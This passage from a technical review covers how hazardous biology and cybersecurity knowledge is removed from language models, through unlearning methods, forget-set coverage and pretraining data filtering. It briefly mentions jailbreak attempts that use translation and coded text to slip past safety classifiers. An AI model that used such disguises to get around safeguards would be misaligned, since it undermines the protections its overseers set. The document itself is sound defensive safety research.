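The text became more repetitive with each removal. Utility in biology fell from 17.8 to 14.2, but in cybersecurity it hardly changed, perhaps because most versions were already close to the maximum.

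The results behind the biology average also differed by method. With RMU, the version written from the name alone did better than the full pipeline on both models, and on Mistral its score of 26.8 exceeded the expert corpus's 24.5. It did worse with RR and ELM, especially with RR on Llama 3, where utility fell from 21.4 to 5.0. The RMU runs lasted at most 100 steps of four texts, so each used about 400 passages or fewer, while ELM used up to 6,400. A method that uses only a few hundred passages may gain little from a more varied collection.

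Xu and colleagues measured variety differently, by how much the texts differ in meaning. The expert biology corpus was the least varied, at 0.137. The textbook scored 0.153, the keyword set 0.181 and the filtered set 0.337. Variety probably helps some methods, but it cannot be the main reason one forget set works better than another.

### ELM: the name enters the objective

A textbook generated from a domain's name is still a set of examples by the time training starts, but Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) also uses the name during training. Gandikota and colleagues treat the language model as a classifier of its own knowledge. If the model assigns a passage a higher probability after a prompt such as "written by an expert in medicine" than after "written by a novice", it has in effect classified the passage as showing medical knowledge.

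ELM turns this judgement into a target for training. At each position in a forget text, it adjusts the original model's probability for every possible next token $x_t$:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

All the probabilities also depend on the preceding text, which the formula omits. The exponent η sets the strength of the adjustment.

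Suppose the next word in a text about sore throats is a remedy, and the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.4 and "honey" 0.2. After the expert prompt, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, and after the novice prompt, they are 0.2 and 0.3. With η = 1, the new weights are 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.13 for "penicillin" and 0.2 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.6 for "honey". "Honey" was half as likely as "penicillin" and is now four and a half times as likely. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, so even a slight difference between the probabilities after the two prompts becomes decisive.

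Training moves the model towards these targets on forget texts and keeps its predictions close to the original ones on retain texts. An optional step for smaller models teaches them to acknowledge the subject and suggest another topic, which is closer to declining to answer than to not knowing the subject.

The method still needs examples. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 texts from the WMDP biology corpus and 1,000 from the cybersecurity one. The training acts on these texts, and the prompts determine what the model should predict there instead. To see how much the prompts contributed, they kept the texts but replaced the prompt-based targets with random ones. On Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy then fell from 64.4% to only 57.9%, whereas the full method brought it down to 29.7%. Naming the concept made almost no difference in cybersecurity, where accuracy was 28.7% with random targets and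 27.2% with the real ones.

ELM also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where biology accuracy fell from 82.7% to 33.1% while MMLU fell only from 80.8% to 78.4%. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge some damage to the model's knowledge of closely related subjects. When they trained the unlearned Zephyr further on the forget texts, its biology accuracy rose to 42.2%, well short of the original 64.4%.

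### When a name has a clear boundary

A name can define an unlearning target much more exactly when the target is a person than when it is a field. Partly for this reason, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds its benchmark around 200 famous people and gives unlearning methods only a name. Jin and colleagues had each model write about the person, then applied gradient ascent to that text. On Llama 3, this removed about as much knowledge of the person as training on Wikipedia passages did, and it did less harm to knowledge of related people and works. On Phi-3 Mini, it removed far more, with slightly more harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia passages contained much irrelevant material.

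*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what such a name covers. It represents knowledge as a graph of triplets, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts), with people and things as nodes and relations as edges. A concept consists of every triplet that includes the target's name. After unlearning, the model should not produce the name when prompted with the associated facts, or the facts when prompted with the name.

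Their method prompts the model for triplets and short descriptions of the target, and lowers the probability of both. It requests new triplets in each training round to catch remaining facts. They tested it on 30 real people, counting only questions that the original model had answered correctly. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the targets fell to 0%. On other people, its accuracy was still 69.8% for names and 84.0% for facts. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles also reached 0% on the targets, but accuracy on other people was only 9.3% for names and 12.4% for facts.

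The generated triplets covered 38% of the facts that Mistral had learned about its targets. When Yamashita and colleagues added a list of relation types to the request, such as place of birth and occupation, coverage rose to 88%. Forgetting was complete in both cases, so it must have extended to facts missing from the triplets, although the descriptions may have mentioned some of these. The fuller specification helped by preserving more knowledge about other people, with accuracy rising to 74.2% for names and 89.1% for facts. A more detailed description may therefore be worth writing even when giving only a name already removes everything the developer tests for.

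It is unclear how much of this applies to weapons. Biosecurity has no list of triplets that defines its scope. Yamashita and colleagues also leave procedural knowledge (how to do something) for future work, but the WMDP threat models are largely sequences of procedures.

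## Incomplete lists: does forgetting spread to facts nobody listed?

Yamashita and colleagues generated a list of triplets that covered only 38% of what the model knew about the targets, but forgetting seemed to spread to facts outside the list. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly for this spread in *Confess What You Know* and found none.

People who want a company to remove their personal details from a model can list the details, but they cannot see which ones the model has memorized. Their list may omit facts the model knows (under-coverage) and include facts it never learned (over-coverage). A developer who lists hazardous knowledge faces the same two problems on a much larger scale.

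### Twenty invented authors

Kim and colleagues used the invented authors from TOFU so that they could control exactly what the model knew about each author. They chose 20 authors as targets and took 15 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten of the 15 pairs for each author, then put five of those ten on the list of facts to forget and left the other five off. The model had never seen the remaining five pairs, which the researchers could add to the list or leave out. They also trained the model on 20 facts about each of 180 other authors, as the facts to retain.

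They then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps without a retain term. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

| Facts | Before unlearning | After, listing known facts only | After, also listing never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but unlisted, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained, other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

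When the list held only known facts, the unlisted facts about the same authors fell to 0.62, but facts about other authors fell nearly as far, to 0.66. Gradient ascent was damaging the model in general, and almost none of the drop in the unlisted facts came from forgetting that spread within the listed authors. The pattern was the same earlier in training, after 24 steps, when the listed facts stood at 0.65, the unlisted ones at 0.90 and the retained ones at 0.89.

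Adding the never-learned facts to the list barely improved removal of the listed facts, but it lowered the score on retained facts to 0.41. The score on unlisted facts also fell further, to 0.38, so a developer who tested only the unlisted facts would have concluded that the longer list worked better.

The controlled test covers one fairly small model and one unlearning method, with five facts per author in each group. Kim and colleagues do not report how much its results vary between runs, so the remaining gap of 0.03 between unlisted and retained facts is too small to interpret.

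### Why an update on one fact changes another

Kim and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. The loss on a fact is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so forgetting a fact means raising its loss. Let $L_D(\theta)$ be the average loss on a set of facts $D$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. The gradient $g_D$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which $L_D$ changes as that parameter increases.

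One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on $F$ fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For any small change δ in the parameters, the change in the loss on another set $D$ is roughly the sum, over all parameters, of how far each one moved times its slope:

$$L_D(\theta + \delta) - L_D(\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_i \delta_i\, g_{D,i} \;=\; \langle \delta, g_D \rangle$$

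The gradient ascent step is $\delta = \eta\, g_F$, so

$$\Delta L_D \;\approx\; \eta\, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

A gradient-ascent step on the forget set spreads forgetting to other facts only where their gradients overlap with the forget set's. If a model has only two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01 and the forget set has gradient (3, 1), then to first order one step raises the loss on the forget set by 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.10. A second set with gradient (2, 1) has an inner product of 7 with the forget set's gradient, so its loss rises by 0.07. A third set with gradient (−1, 3) has an inner product of zero, so its loss doesn't change, however closely its subject is related to the forget set.

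To separate real spread from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the rise in loss on the retained facts from the rise on the unlisted ones:

$$\Delta L_{\text{unlisted}} - \Delta L_{\text{retained}} \;\approx\; \eta\,\big(\langle g_{\text{listed}}, g_{\text{unlisted}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{listed}}, g_{\text{retained}}\rangle\big)$$

They recomputed the right-hand side at every step of the first run. It stayed near zero, while the same measure for the listed facts rose sharply.

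The calculation also shows why over-coverage does damage. When half the list consists of never-learned facts, half of each update comes from their gradient. That gradient overlapped far more with the gradient of the retained facts than the known facts' gradient did. Kim and colleagues reason that a never-learned fact has no stored content for the update to act on, so the update changes parameters that the model uses for everything. Gradient size probably matters too, because an answer with a probability near 1 produces a gradient close to zero, while an unlikely answer produces a large one. Gradient ascent therefore initially pushes hardest on facts the model has not learned.

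The formula is an approximation for one small step, and it does not predict which facts will have overlapping gradients. Methods other than gradient ascent use different forget losses, with different gradients, so forgetting may spread further from the same list. The formula also assumes that the model has already learned the facts, so it does not address the separate problem of unlabelled text during pretraining.

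*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar algebra to remove the need for a forget set. Its method, RELOAD, saves the gradient of the whole training set at the end of training, then subtracts the gradient of the retain set, which leaves the gradient of everything else. This would reach unlisted facts only if the retain set were free of hazardous text, and any that nobody had noticed would still be in it. The paper also reports repairing models successfully when only 10% of the corrupted training data had been identified. The corrupted examples may share a fault that gives them similar gradients, in which case the formula would predict that forgetting spreads to the unidentified ones.

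### Better lists, better forgetting

If forgetting mostly stays with the listed facts, more complete lists should work better, and in two other experiments they did. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested five methods on forget sets that covered different shares of what a model knew about a person or thing. Higher coverage improved forgetting for most of the methods. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) started from lists with at least 90% coverage, then lowered that minimum. Forgetting became weaker, while knowledge of neighbouring subjects stayed fairly stable.

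A model can still recall even a listed fact when asked about it in different words. In one test on Harry Potter, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that models still reproduced over 90% of the answers' wording when the questions were rephrased, regardless of the forgetting method used.

Yamashita and colleagues' result is the exception. Their method also suppresses the target's name. All facts about the person share that name, which may give them a common component for the update to act on. Their targets were also real people, who presumably appeared in many of the model's training documents, whereas Kim and colleagues' model was trained on only ten short answers about each target.

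For some requests, narrow forgetting is the right outcome. *FAME* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants a model to forget their contact details but keep other facts about them. Most benchmarks cannot test narrow forgetting systematically, because it is difficult to write questions that isolate individual facts.

### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues address both kinds of bad coverage by getting the list from the model itself. Their method, CONFS, gives the model only a person's name and prompts it five times for everything it can state about that person. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, breaks the replies into single facts. When a fact mentions something with details of its own, such as a book, CONFS asks a follow-up question, such as when the book came out. It turns each fact into a question, has the model answer the question five times, and drops facts that the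 model does not repeat consistently. The process took about four minutes per author.

For the 20 TOFU authors, this produced 300 questions. Kim and colleagues compared them with the 400 questions and answers used to teach the model about those authors. Recall was 38% and precision was 43%. Asking the model for general text about each author, as RWKU does, produced 4,000 questions, but recall was only 16% and precision was 26%. The consistency check raised the first method's precision from 23% to 43%.

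With gradient ascent, the CONFS list reduced the average probability of the targets' answers to 0.37 and left that of the retained facts at 0.62. With the original 400 questions, these figures were 0.30 and 0.33, so the incomplete list removed slightly less of the target knowledge and preserved much more of the retained facts.

These numbers are hard to explain if forgetting did not spread at all. The CONFS list missed 62% of the original answers. If those had fallen only as far as the retained facts, to 0.62, they alone would have contributed 0.39 to the average, more than the 0.37 measured for all the answers. Some of the missed answers must therefore have fallen further than general damage explains. Part of the reason is probably that coverage was scored strictly. An original answer often combines several facts in one sentence, and it counted as missed unless a single CONFS question covered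 all of it. In more than half of the missed answers, at least one of the facts was on the list.

CONFS is built for facts about people and things. Kim and colleagues say that procedural knowledge, which Yamashita and colleagues also left uncovered, may need a different approach.

Xu and colleagues apply the idea to whole domains. Their method, BiForget, has the target model rephrase each statement when the request is to forget particular statements. For a broad domain, the target model first lists topics or characters, then writes texts about them until new texts add little variety. BiForget then uses more forceful prompts to draw out knowledge that ordinary questions miss. Zhu and colleagues had relied on an outside model to write their textbooks, whose knowledge may differ from the target model's.

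On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BiForget did better than the expert corpus in biology and worse in cybersecurity. The table gives percentages of correct answers after unlearning. The original model scored 71.1% in biology, 47.2% in cybersecurity and 63.8% on MMLU.

| Method | Forget set | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Expert corpus | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |
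| ELM | Expert corpus | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |
| OBLIVIATE | Expert corpus | 32.1 | 25.7 | 61.7 |
| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker cybersecurity results to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which makes its texts represent the domain less faithfully. The biology results are impressive for a forget set less than half the size of the expert one, and experts wrote the test questions independently of it. But nobody checked which of the tested facts appeared in the generated texts, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting spread to facts those texts left out.

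Rephrasing individual statements helped less consistently. On the smallest TOFU task, it raised OBLIVIATE's forget-quality score from 0.08 to 0.92, but four other methods gained only 0.02 to 0.13. Rephrasing only adds new wordings of facts already on the list.

### Adding the facts that support a target

An unlisted fact can also let a model work out a listed one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Harry Potter in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer this if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is their father.

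Their method, DUMIC, searches for these supporting facts. It starts from one of the two names in the target fact, prompts the model for related people and things, and extends chains of facts until they reach the other name. It also reads candidate names from the model's internal activations, because the model's replies leave some out. A language model then discards any chain that does not imply the target.

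Forgetting every supporting fact would do a lot of damage, so DUMIC looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. A fact weighs more if the model is more confident of it. In the Weasley example, forgetting either father–child fact would break the chain, and DUMIC would select the one the model was less confident of. For 100 target facts and the model Qwen3.5-27B, this produced a forget set of 236 facts, compared with 616 if every supporting fact had been included.

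Wang and colleagues score how thoroughly unlearning breaks or weakens the supporting chains. A chain gets the full score of 1 if the model answers wrongly about any fact in it. They also measure locality, the share of answers about other nearby facts that stay the same. With gradient ascent on Qwen, the results were:

| Forget set | Chain score | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
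| Targets and minimum cut (DUMIC) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The minimum cut mattered more on another model, Gemma 4 31B. Forgetting all the supporting facts reduced locality to zero, while locality stayed at 0.91 with DUMIC.

A larger forget set might have raised the score whatever it contained, so Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples to check. DUMIC still scored higher with all five unlearning methods they tried, but its locality was lower every time. The gains ranged from 0.033 to 0.167, and four of the five were below 0.07. The score also favors DUMIC because it rises when a model loses the kind of fact that DUMIC adds to the list.

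The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, perhaps because the search found fewer of the chains behind the additional targets. A hazardous field contains far more than 200 facts, and many of their supporting facts may be ordinary science that the developer wants to keep.

### From invented people to a technical field

Forgetting probably spreads less among facts about invented authors than among almost any other facts. An author's birthplace implies nothing about her awards, and Kim and colleagues' model learned each fact from a separate question. Facts in a technical field share vocabulary, explain one another, and appear together in many training documents, so their gradients may overlap more.

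Wang and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Unlearning only the 100 Harry Potter targets produced chain scores of 0.56 to 0.84 on Qwen, depending on the method, even though 85% to 95% of answers about other nearby facts stayed the same. General damage that small would be unlikely to break so many chains. But the targets were the facts with the most supporting chains, so some may count as supporting facts in other targets' chains despite being on the list. The effect was also weaker on Gemma, with scores of 0.11 to 0.57.

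The best evidence that forgetting spreads in a technical field comes from Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B using random samples of the WMDP biology forget set. The full set lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 64.7% to 30.5%. A random 5% lowered it to 28.0% after longer training, and MMLU accuracy was less than one point below the full-set result. Even a 1% sample was enough for a similar drop after more than 70 passes. They add that the original RMU runs used only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles.

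Pal and colleagues think a small number of keywords causes the effect. They had a language model pick out the words in the sample most relevant to biosecurity, then ran RMU on those words alone. This produced most of the forgetting, and the model wrote gibberish when asked to continue biology texts. If they are right, forgetting should spread to an unlisted topic to the extent that it shares vocabulary with the listed ones. Pal and colleagues also suspect that the forget texts are strongly correlated, and that the effect would shrink if they were not.

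However, a random sample is a much easier test than a real omission. Five percent of the biology papers, chosen at random, would probably include some from every major topic, whereas an expert who overlooks a route to a weapon leaves out all the papers on it.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting fades with distance from the target. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five questions per article. For influenza B virus, the closest articles cover other kinds of influenza, herd immunity ranks somewhere between 250 and 500, and articles beyond rank 500 are essentially unrelated. The team tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most on questions close to the targets and, for nearly all the methods, recovered as distance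 increased.

Scores fell much less on the closest neighbours than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Some of the gap may come from the questions, though, because the correct option is B or C in 82% of the generated ones. A model with no knowledge of the subject could score about 40% on them by favouring those letters, compared with 25% for guessing on WMDP. The gap also shrinks considerably when the researchers measure distance by the similarity of the articles' content instead of their rank.

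RMU and ELM, the two methods compared across models, each produced nearly identical curves across model families. The curves differed between methods, which suggests that the choice of method strongly affects how far forgetting spreads from a given list.

To test the developer's problem directly, researchers would leave every text on one hazardous subtopic out of the forget set and then ask the model about that subtopic. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge with RMU barely changed accuracy in hazardous chemistry but sharply reduced it in ordinary virology. An overlooked branch of biology is closer to the forget texts than chemistry is, but it may have less in common with them than ordinary virology does.

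## Anthropic's comparison of ways to recognise weapons content

Data filtering relies less than unlearning on forgetting that spreads from listed facts to unlisted ones, because a detector can judge every document in the training corpus, including documents on subtopics its makers never considered. How well it judges them depends on how its makers specified the target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of specification within one project at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text, then train new models on what remained.

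### Five kinds of detector

Each detector scores documents for harmfulness, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold.

| Detector | What specifies the target | What scores the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitution | Written rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Labelled examples | A small language model |
| Holdout loss | Examples of harmful documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
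| FastText | Labelled examples | A simple word-counting model |
| Named entities | A list of names | A text search |

Chen and colleagues built the prompted detector by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a constitution and having it flag documents that violated the rules. A large model can apply a rule to content that the rule doesn't name, because it already knows a lot about the subject. If a rule covered advice on medicines, the model would probably flag a page about a drug that the rule's writers had never heard of. Whoever writes the constitution still has to decide what to describe, and Chen and colleagues also tried a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of weapons content.

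The fine-tuned classifier is a much smaller model trained on texts labelled harmful or harmless. It follows the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes the training examples from a constitution.

Holdout loss compares how well an ordinary base model and a model specialised in harmful content predict the same document. Chen and colleagues call the specialised model a canary model. They built one canary by training a model further on harmful documents and another by putting harmful documents in a model's prompt. The comparison uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token. A document counts as harmful if the canary's perplexity is significantly lower than the base model's.

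Suppose a canary for medicine has a perplexity of 8 on an article about asthma, while the base model has 12. The gap suggests that the article is medical. A nursery rhyme might have a perplexity of 3 under both models, so it would not be flagged, even though the canary predicts it more easily than the asthma article. ELM similarly compares expert and novice prompts, but it defines the target by name, whereas the canary method uses example documents.

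FastText scores a document using only its words and pairs of adjacent words. It learns a list of numbers for each word and pair from the labelled examples, then combines these lists into a score. A pair such as "sore throat" can therefore count as evidence of medical content, but the model cannot detect an argument that runs across a paragraph.

The named-entity detector needs no training. It searches a document for names on a list and scores the document by how densely they occur. A medical version might use a list of drug names. It would miss a page that described a treatment without naming the drug, and it might flag a pharmacy's price list.

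### The test on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing the detectors, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents. A version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted constitution had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Chen and colleagues didn't test the named-entity detector this way because they had designed it to catch only part of the target.

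The scores are high, but the task was much easier than filtering the web. Every document answered a science question, so the test had no news stories, source code or long review articles that mention a hazardous fact once. The top-scoring detector used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the harmless documents, and a close variant of it had written the harmful ones. Text in the model's own style may have been unusually easy for it to classify.

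Harmful documents are also much rarer on the web. If half of the test documents were harmful and the fine-tuned classifier made as many false positives as false negatives, an F1 score of 0.94 would mean that it caught 94% of harmful documents and flagged 6% of harmless ones. At those rates, in a corpus where one document in 1,000 is harmful, it would flag about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it caught. Under the same assumptions, the prompted constitution, with an F1 score of 0.96, would flag about 42. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged content and found that it matched the information they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter is precise, but it doesn't show how much harmful content the filter missed.

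### What a 33% reduction means

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier and built two other filters on top of that classifier. One added the prompted constitution in a two-step process, and the other used the named-entity list in parallel to flag documents.

For each comparison, Anthropic trained one model on unfiltered text and another on filtered text. It drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise, the second model might have scored worse just because it had less to learn from.

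They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions and expressed the result relative to the unfiltered model, after subtracting the 25% that random guessing would score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - 25\%}$$

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that it brought the model down to guessing. The fine-tuned classifier on its own became their chosen filter. In a medium-sized model, it reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%:

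$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Chen and colleagues report a 33% relative reduction in accuracy above chance, so the filtered model kept about two thirds of it. The absolute reduction was only 2.9 percentage points, or about 49 fewer correct answers if they used all 1,681 of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions.

Both accuracies have a margin of error of 0.4 points. Shifting them by that much in opposite directions puts the reduction between 25% and 41%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Cues in the answer options also make the reduction harder to interpret. Neither model can have exploited answer length well, since using length alone scores 46% in biology, but they may have gained some of their points above chance from weaker cues. Filtering out weapons content would not remove the ability to use those cues, so the loss of actual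 knowledge could be greater than a third.

The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, 33.7% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% to knowing about 8%. Four more capable open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. If the model at 86% lost the same share of the answers it knew, it would still score about 66% on biology, far above chance. The experiment does not show whether a filter would remove the same share from a model that knew much more.

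At the threshold they selected, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in the harmless abilities they tested, which were academic chemistry and biology, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code. Across other thresholds, only the mathematics results were unclear, with filtering lowering the score at some and raising it at others. The chemistry and biology results matter most because an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in those subjects. But if the unfiltered model's accuracy in them was also close to chance, a moderate loss would have been hard to detect.

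In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien described these results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering project he led. But Anthropic later decided that filtering was not well suited to chemical and biological weapons.

### The ranking reverses

Chen and colleagues compared the three filters by how much hazardous knowledge each removed and how much academic chemistry and biology it preserved. Adding the named-entity list to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve results. They think the classifier, which was trained on examples, may already have caught much of the harmful content that contained the listed names.

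The prompted constitution was the best detector on synthetic documents, but adding it to the two-step filter made the filter worse. WMDP accuracy rose slightly above that of the unfiltered model.

The rise may be noise. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so a gain of 0.4 points, equal to the margin of error on each accuracy figure, would produce a score of 1.05. The replacement documents could also have taught the model some relevant science. It is harder to explain why accuracy did not fall, because the fine-tuned classifier clearly reduced it when used alone.

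Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic test may have been a poor guide to performance on the web because real training documents differ from synthetic ones. This is plausible because the test was narrow. But the fine-tuned classifier had scored similarly on the same test and faced the same change in documents, and a language model had also written many of its training examples. Their explanation therefore works only if the change harmed the prompted constitution more, which might have happened if part of that detector's high score came from judging text in its own style.

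They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues found a similar advantage for fine-tuning when screening conversations with Claude for chemical-weapons content. They compared fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first received only instructions, the second also reasoned step by step, and the third had 32 examples from the fine-tuned classifiers' training data in its prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attempts to get around the safeguards than any of the prompted versions, and caused fewer extra refusals in ordinary conversations.

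This supports the second explanation, but it also suggests that a few dozen examples in a prompt cannot replace training on a large set. The comparison is less informative about web documents, most of which are not written to deceive a filter. The attempts relied on disguises such as translation and coded text, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the fine-tuned classifiers on many such disguises.

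### Was it a contest between words and examples?

Sharma and colleagues' method makes the result weaker evidence against written descriptions, because the fine-tuned classifier's labels also came from one. A language model turned the written rules into examples and labelled them accordingly. The classifier could learn details that the rules left open, but only as that model filled them in. Chen and colleagues were in effect comparing a description converted into many examples with a description applied directly by a larger model.

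Chen and colleagues also did not test the prompted constitution alone in pretraining. All three filters included the fine-tuned classifier, and the two-step filter probably removed a different set of documents than the classifier did alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for screening conversations, in which a classifier that takes little compute checks everything and a more accurate one examines only what the first has flagged. The first can flag more because the second will clear many of its false alarms. If Chen and colleagues' filter worked this way, the second step could only remove documents that the first had flagged, so a harmful document would stay in the training data if either the fine-tuned classifier missed it or Claude 3.5 Sonnet cleared it.

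Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the fine-tuned classifier flags 1,000 documents, of which 400 teach the model something that WMDP tests. If the prompted model in the second step confirms 300 of them, of which 200 are relevant, precision rises from 40% to 67%. But half of the relevant documents that the first step caught go back into the training data, so the combined filter removes less knowledge. Relaxing the first step's threshold could make up for this, but only if the prompted model confirmed enough of the additional documents.

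Rathi and Radford tested whether better classifiers of medical text make better filters. To control for the amount of text removed, they set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens, then trained models on the filtered text. Classifiers with higher F1 scores, measured on real web documents rather than synthetic ones, made better filters. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with equal amounts removed. They did vary the thresholds and plot the loss of hazardous knowledge against the loss of academic science, which partly compensates. But a filter that removes very few relevant documents would show almost no loss of either at any threshold they tried.

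A detector can also correctly identify what a document contains but misjudge whether removing it will help. Rathi and Radford point out that some documents contribute to a skill without containing knowledge from the domain, while others contain such knowledge but contribute little. *DETER* (2026) raises the related possibility that the best texts for training models to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining may differ from the ones to filter out.

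This may matter for WMDP because the proxy knowledge it tests appears in ordinary research papers, and a careful reader applying rules about weapons might let most of them through. The prompted constitution did recognise answers to WMDP questions in the synthetic test, but those answers addressed the questions directly, and the same facts could look harmless in a paper on vaccines. A filter that followed the written description faithfully might then remove the documents that most concerned its writers without changing the WMDP score.

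## Deep Ignorance: from an expert corpus to a filter for the whole training set

Unlike Chen and colleagues, who started with written rules about weapons, O'Brien and colleagues started with research papers. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. They used the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget corpus to build a filter for a pretraining corpus of 410 million documents, then trained models from scratch on the remaining documents.

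### From papers to terms to a classifier

The first stage of the filter is a list of technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the papers and extracted specialised vocabulary that would rarely occur in ordinary text. It then judged each term on its own against a written description of biological risks. The team counted how often each remaining term occurred in the forget papers and in WMDP's general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of those occurrences were in the forget papers. This rule is loose, because the general papers outnumber the forget papers by almost three to one and a term could therefore pass by being about twice as common per paper in the forget papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

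In the second stage, a classifier reviews the flagged documents. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Of these, 67,517 were examples of the target, and experts had chosen fewer than a quarter of those examples.

| Source of the target examples | Documents |
|---|---|
| Papers from the expert corpus | 15,231 |
| A model's rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 |
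| Web documents that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to the target | 6,485 |

The team added the rewrites so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside research papers. Llama labelled the web documents using a written description of the target's categories. It was instructed to count borderline text as part of the target and to lean towards including technical text about COVID. Written descriptions therefore shaped both the choice of terms and the labels for this example-based filter.

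The classifier scores each part of a document from 0 to 1, and the team set the threshold at 0.0105, so a document could fail because of a single passage rated about 99% likely to be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues say they chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

### What the filtered models knew

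Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with much more academic and instructional text. The strong filter used the term list alone in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where the classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged and cleared nearly half of them, so the filter removed 4.96%.

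The team also tried the classifier in pretraining. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25% on either version of the WMDP biology test. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Final-phase filter | WMDP, fill-in | WMDP, multiple choice | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
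| List (strong) | List | 24.4 | 35.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List (weak) | List and classifier | 26.8 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 25.7 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
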